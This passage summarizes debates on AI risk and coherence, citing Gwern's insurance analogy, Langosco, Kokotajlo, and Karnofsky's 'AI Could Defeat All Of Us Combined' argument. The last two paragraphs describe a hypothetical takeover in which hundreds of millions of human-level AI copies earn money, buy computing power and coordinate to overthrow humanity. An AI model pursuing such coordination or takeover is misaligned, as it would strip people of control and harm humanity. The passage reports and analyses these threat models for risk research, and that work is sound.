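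Accidents may also become worse as systems become more powerful. Gwern compares this to an insurance company that takes on more contracts. Suppose losses are independent and average $1,000 per contract, with a standard deviation of $1,000. With 100 contracts, the total loss is typically within about $10,000 of the expected $100,000, and with 10,000 contracts, within about $100,000 of the expected $10 million. The variation falls from 10% of the expected total to 1%, but grows tenfold in dollars. Similarly, a more powerful AI system could make fewer errors relative to how much it does and still cause larger accidents.

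Another participant, the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco, would focus on a system's influence on its environment instead of its coherence. Humans may be incoherent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never arise by chance. He thinks a system that is good enough at achieving results is dangerous even if its objectives are complicated and hard to describe. He also expects sufficiently general systems to eventually stop making mistakes that humans can exploit. This is close to assuming efficiency, although he thinks the danger could come earlier.

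Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, suggests replacing "intelligence" with "intelligence multiplied by coherence" in the usual arguments about AI risk. He thinks the arguments still hold because developers train AI systems to get things done, which requires both intelligence and coherence. A system too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete with more coherent systems for customers.

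Kokotajlo also rejects the claim that most work on AI risk assumes AI systems will be more coherent than people. He already plans for systems that are about as incoherent as humans, at least at first, and hopes that people can use them to end the most dangerous period. Evidence that AI systems are as incoherent as people therefore gives him no reason to worry less.

Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that enough AI systems with only human-level abilities could be dangerous. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more computers.

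Karnofsky assumes here that the copies would want to overthrow humanity and would coordinate with one another. His argument therefore requires many copies to work toward a common goal, but it doesn't require any of them to be superhuman. Working together might be difficult if their goals varied from copy to copy. But even if only 1% of 300 million copies shared a goal, that would be 3 million copies.
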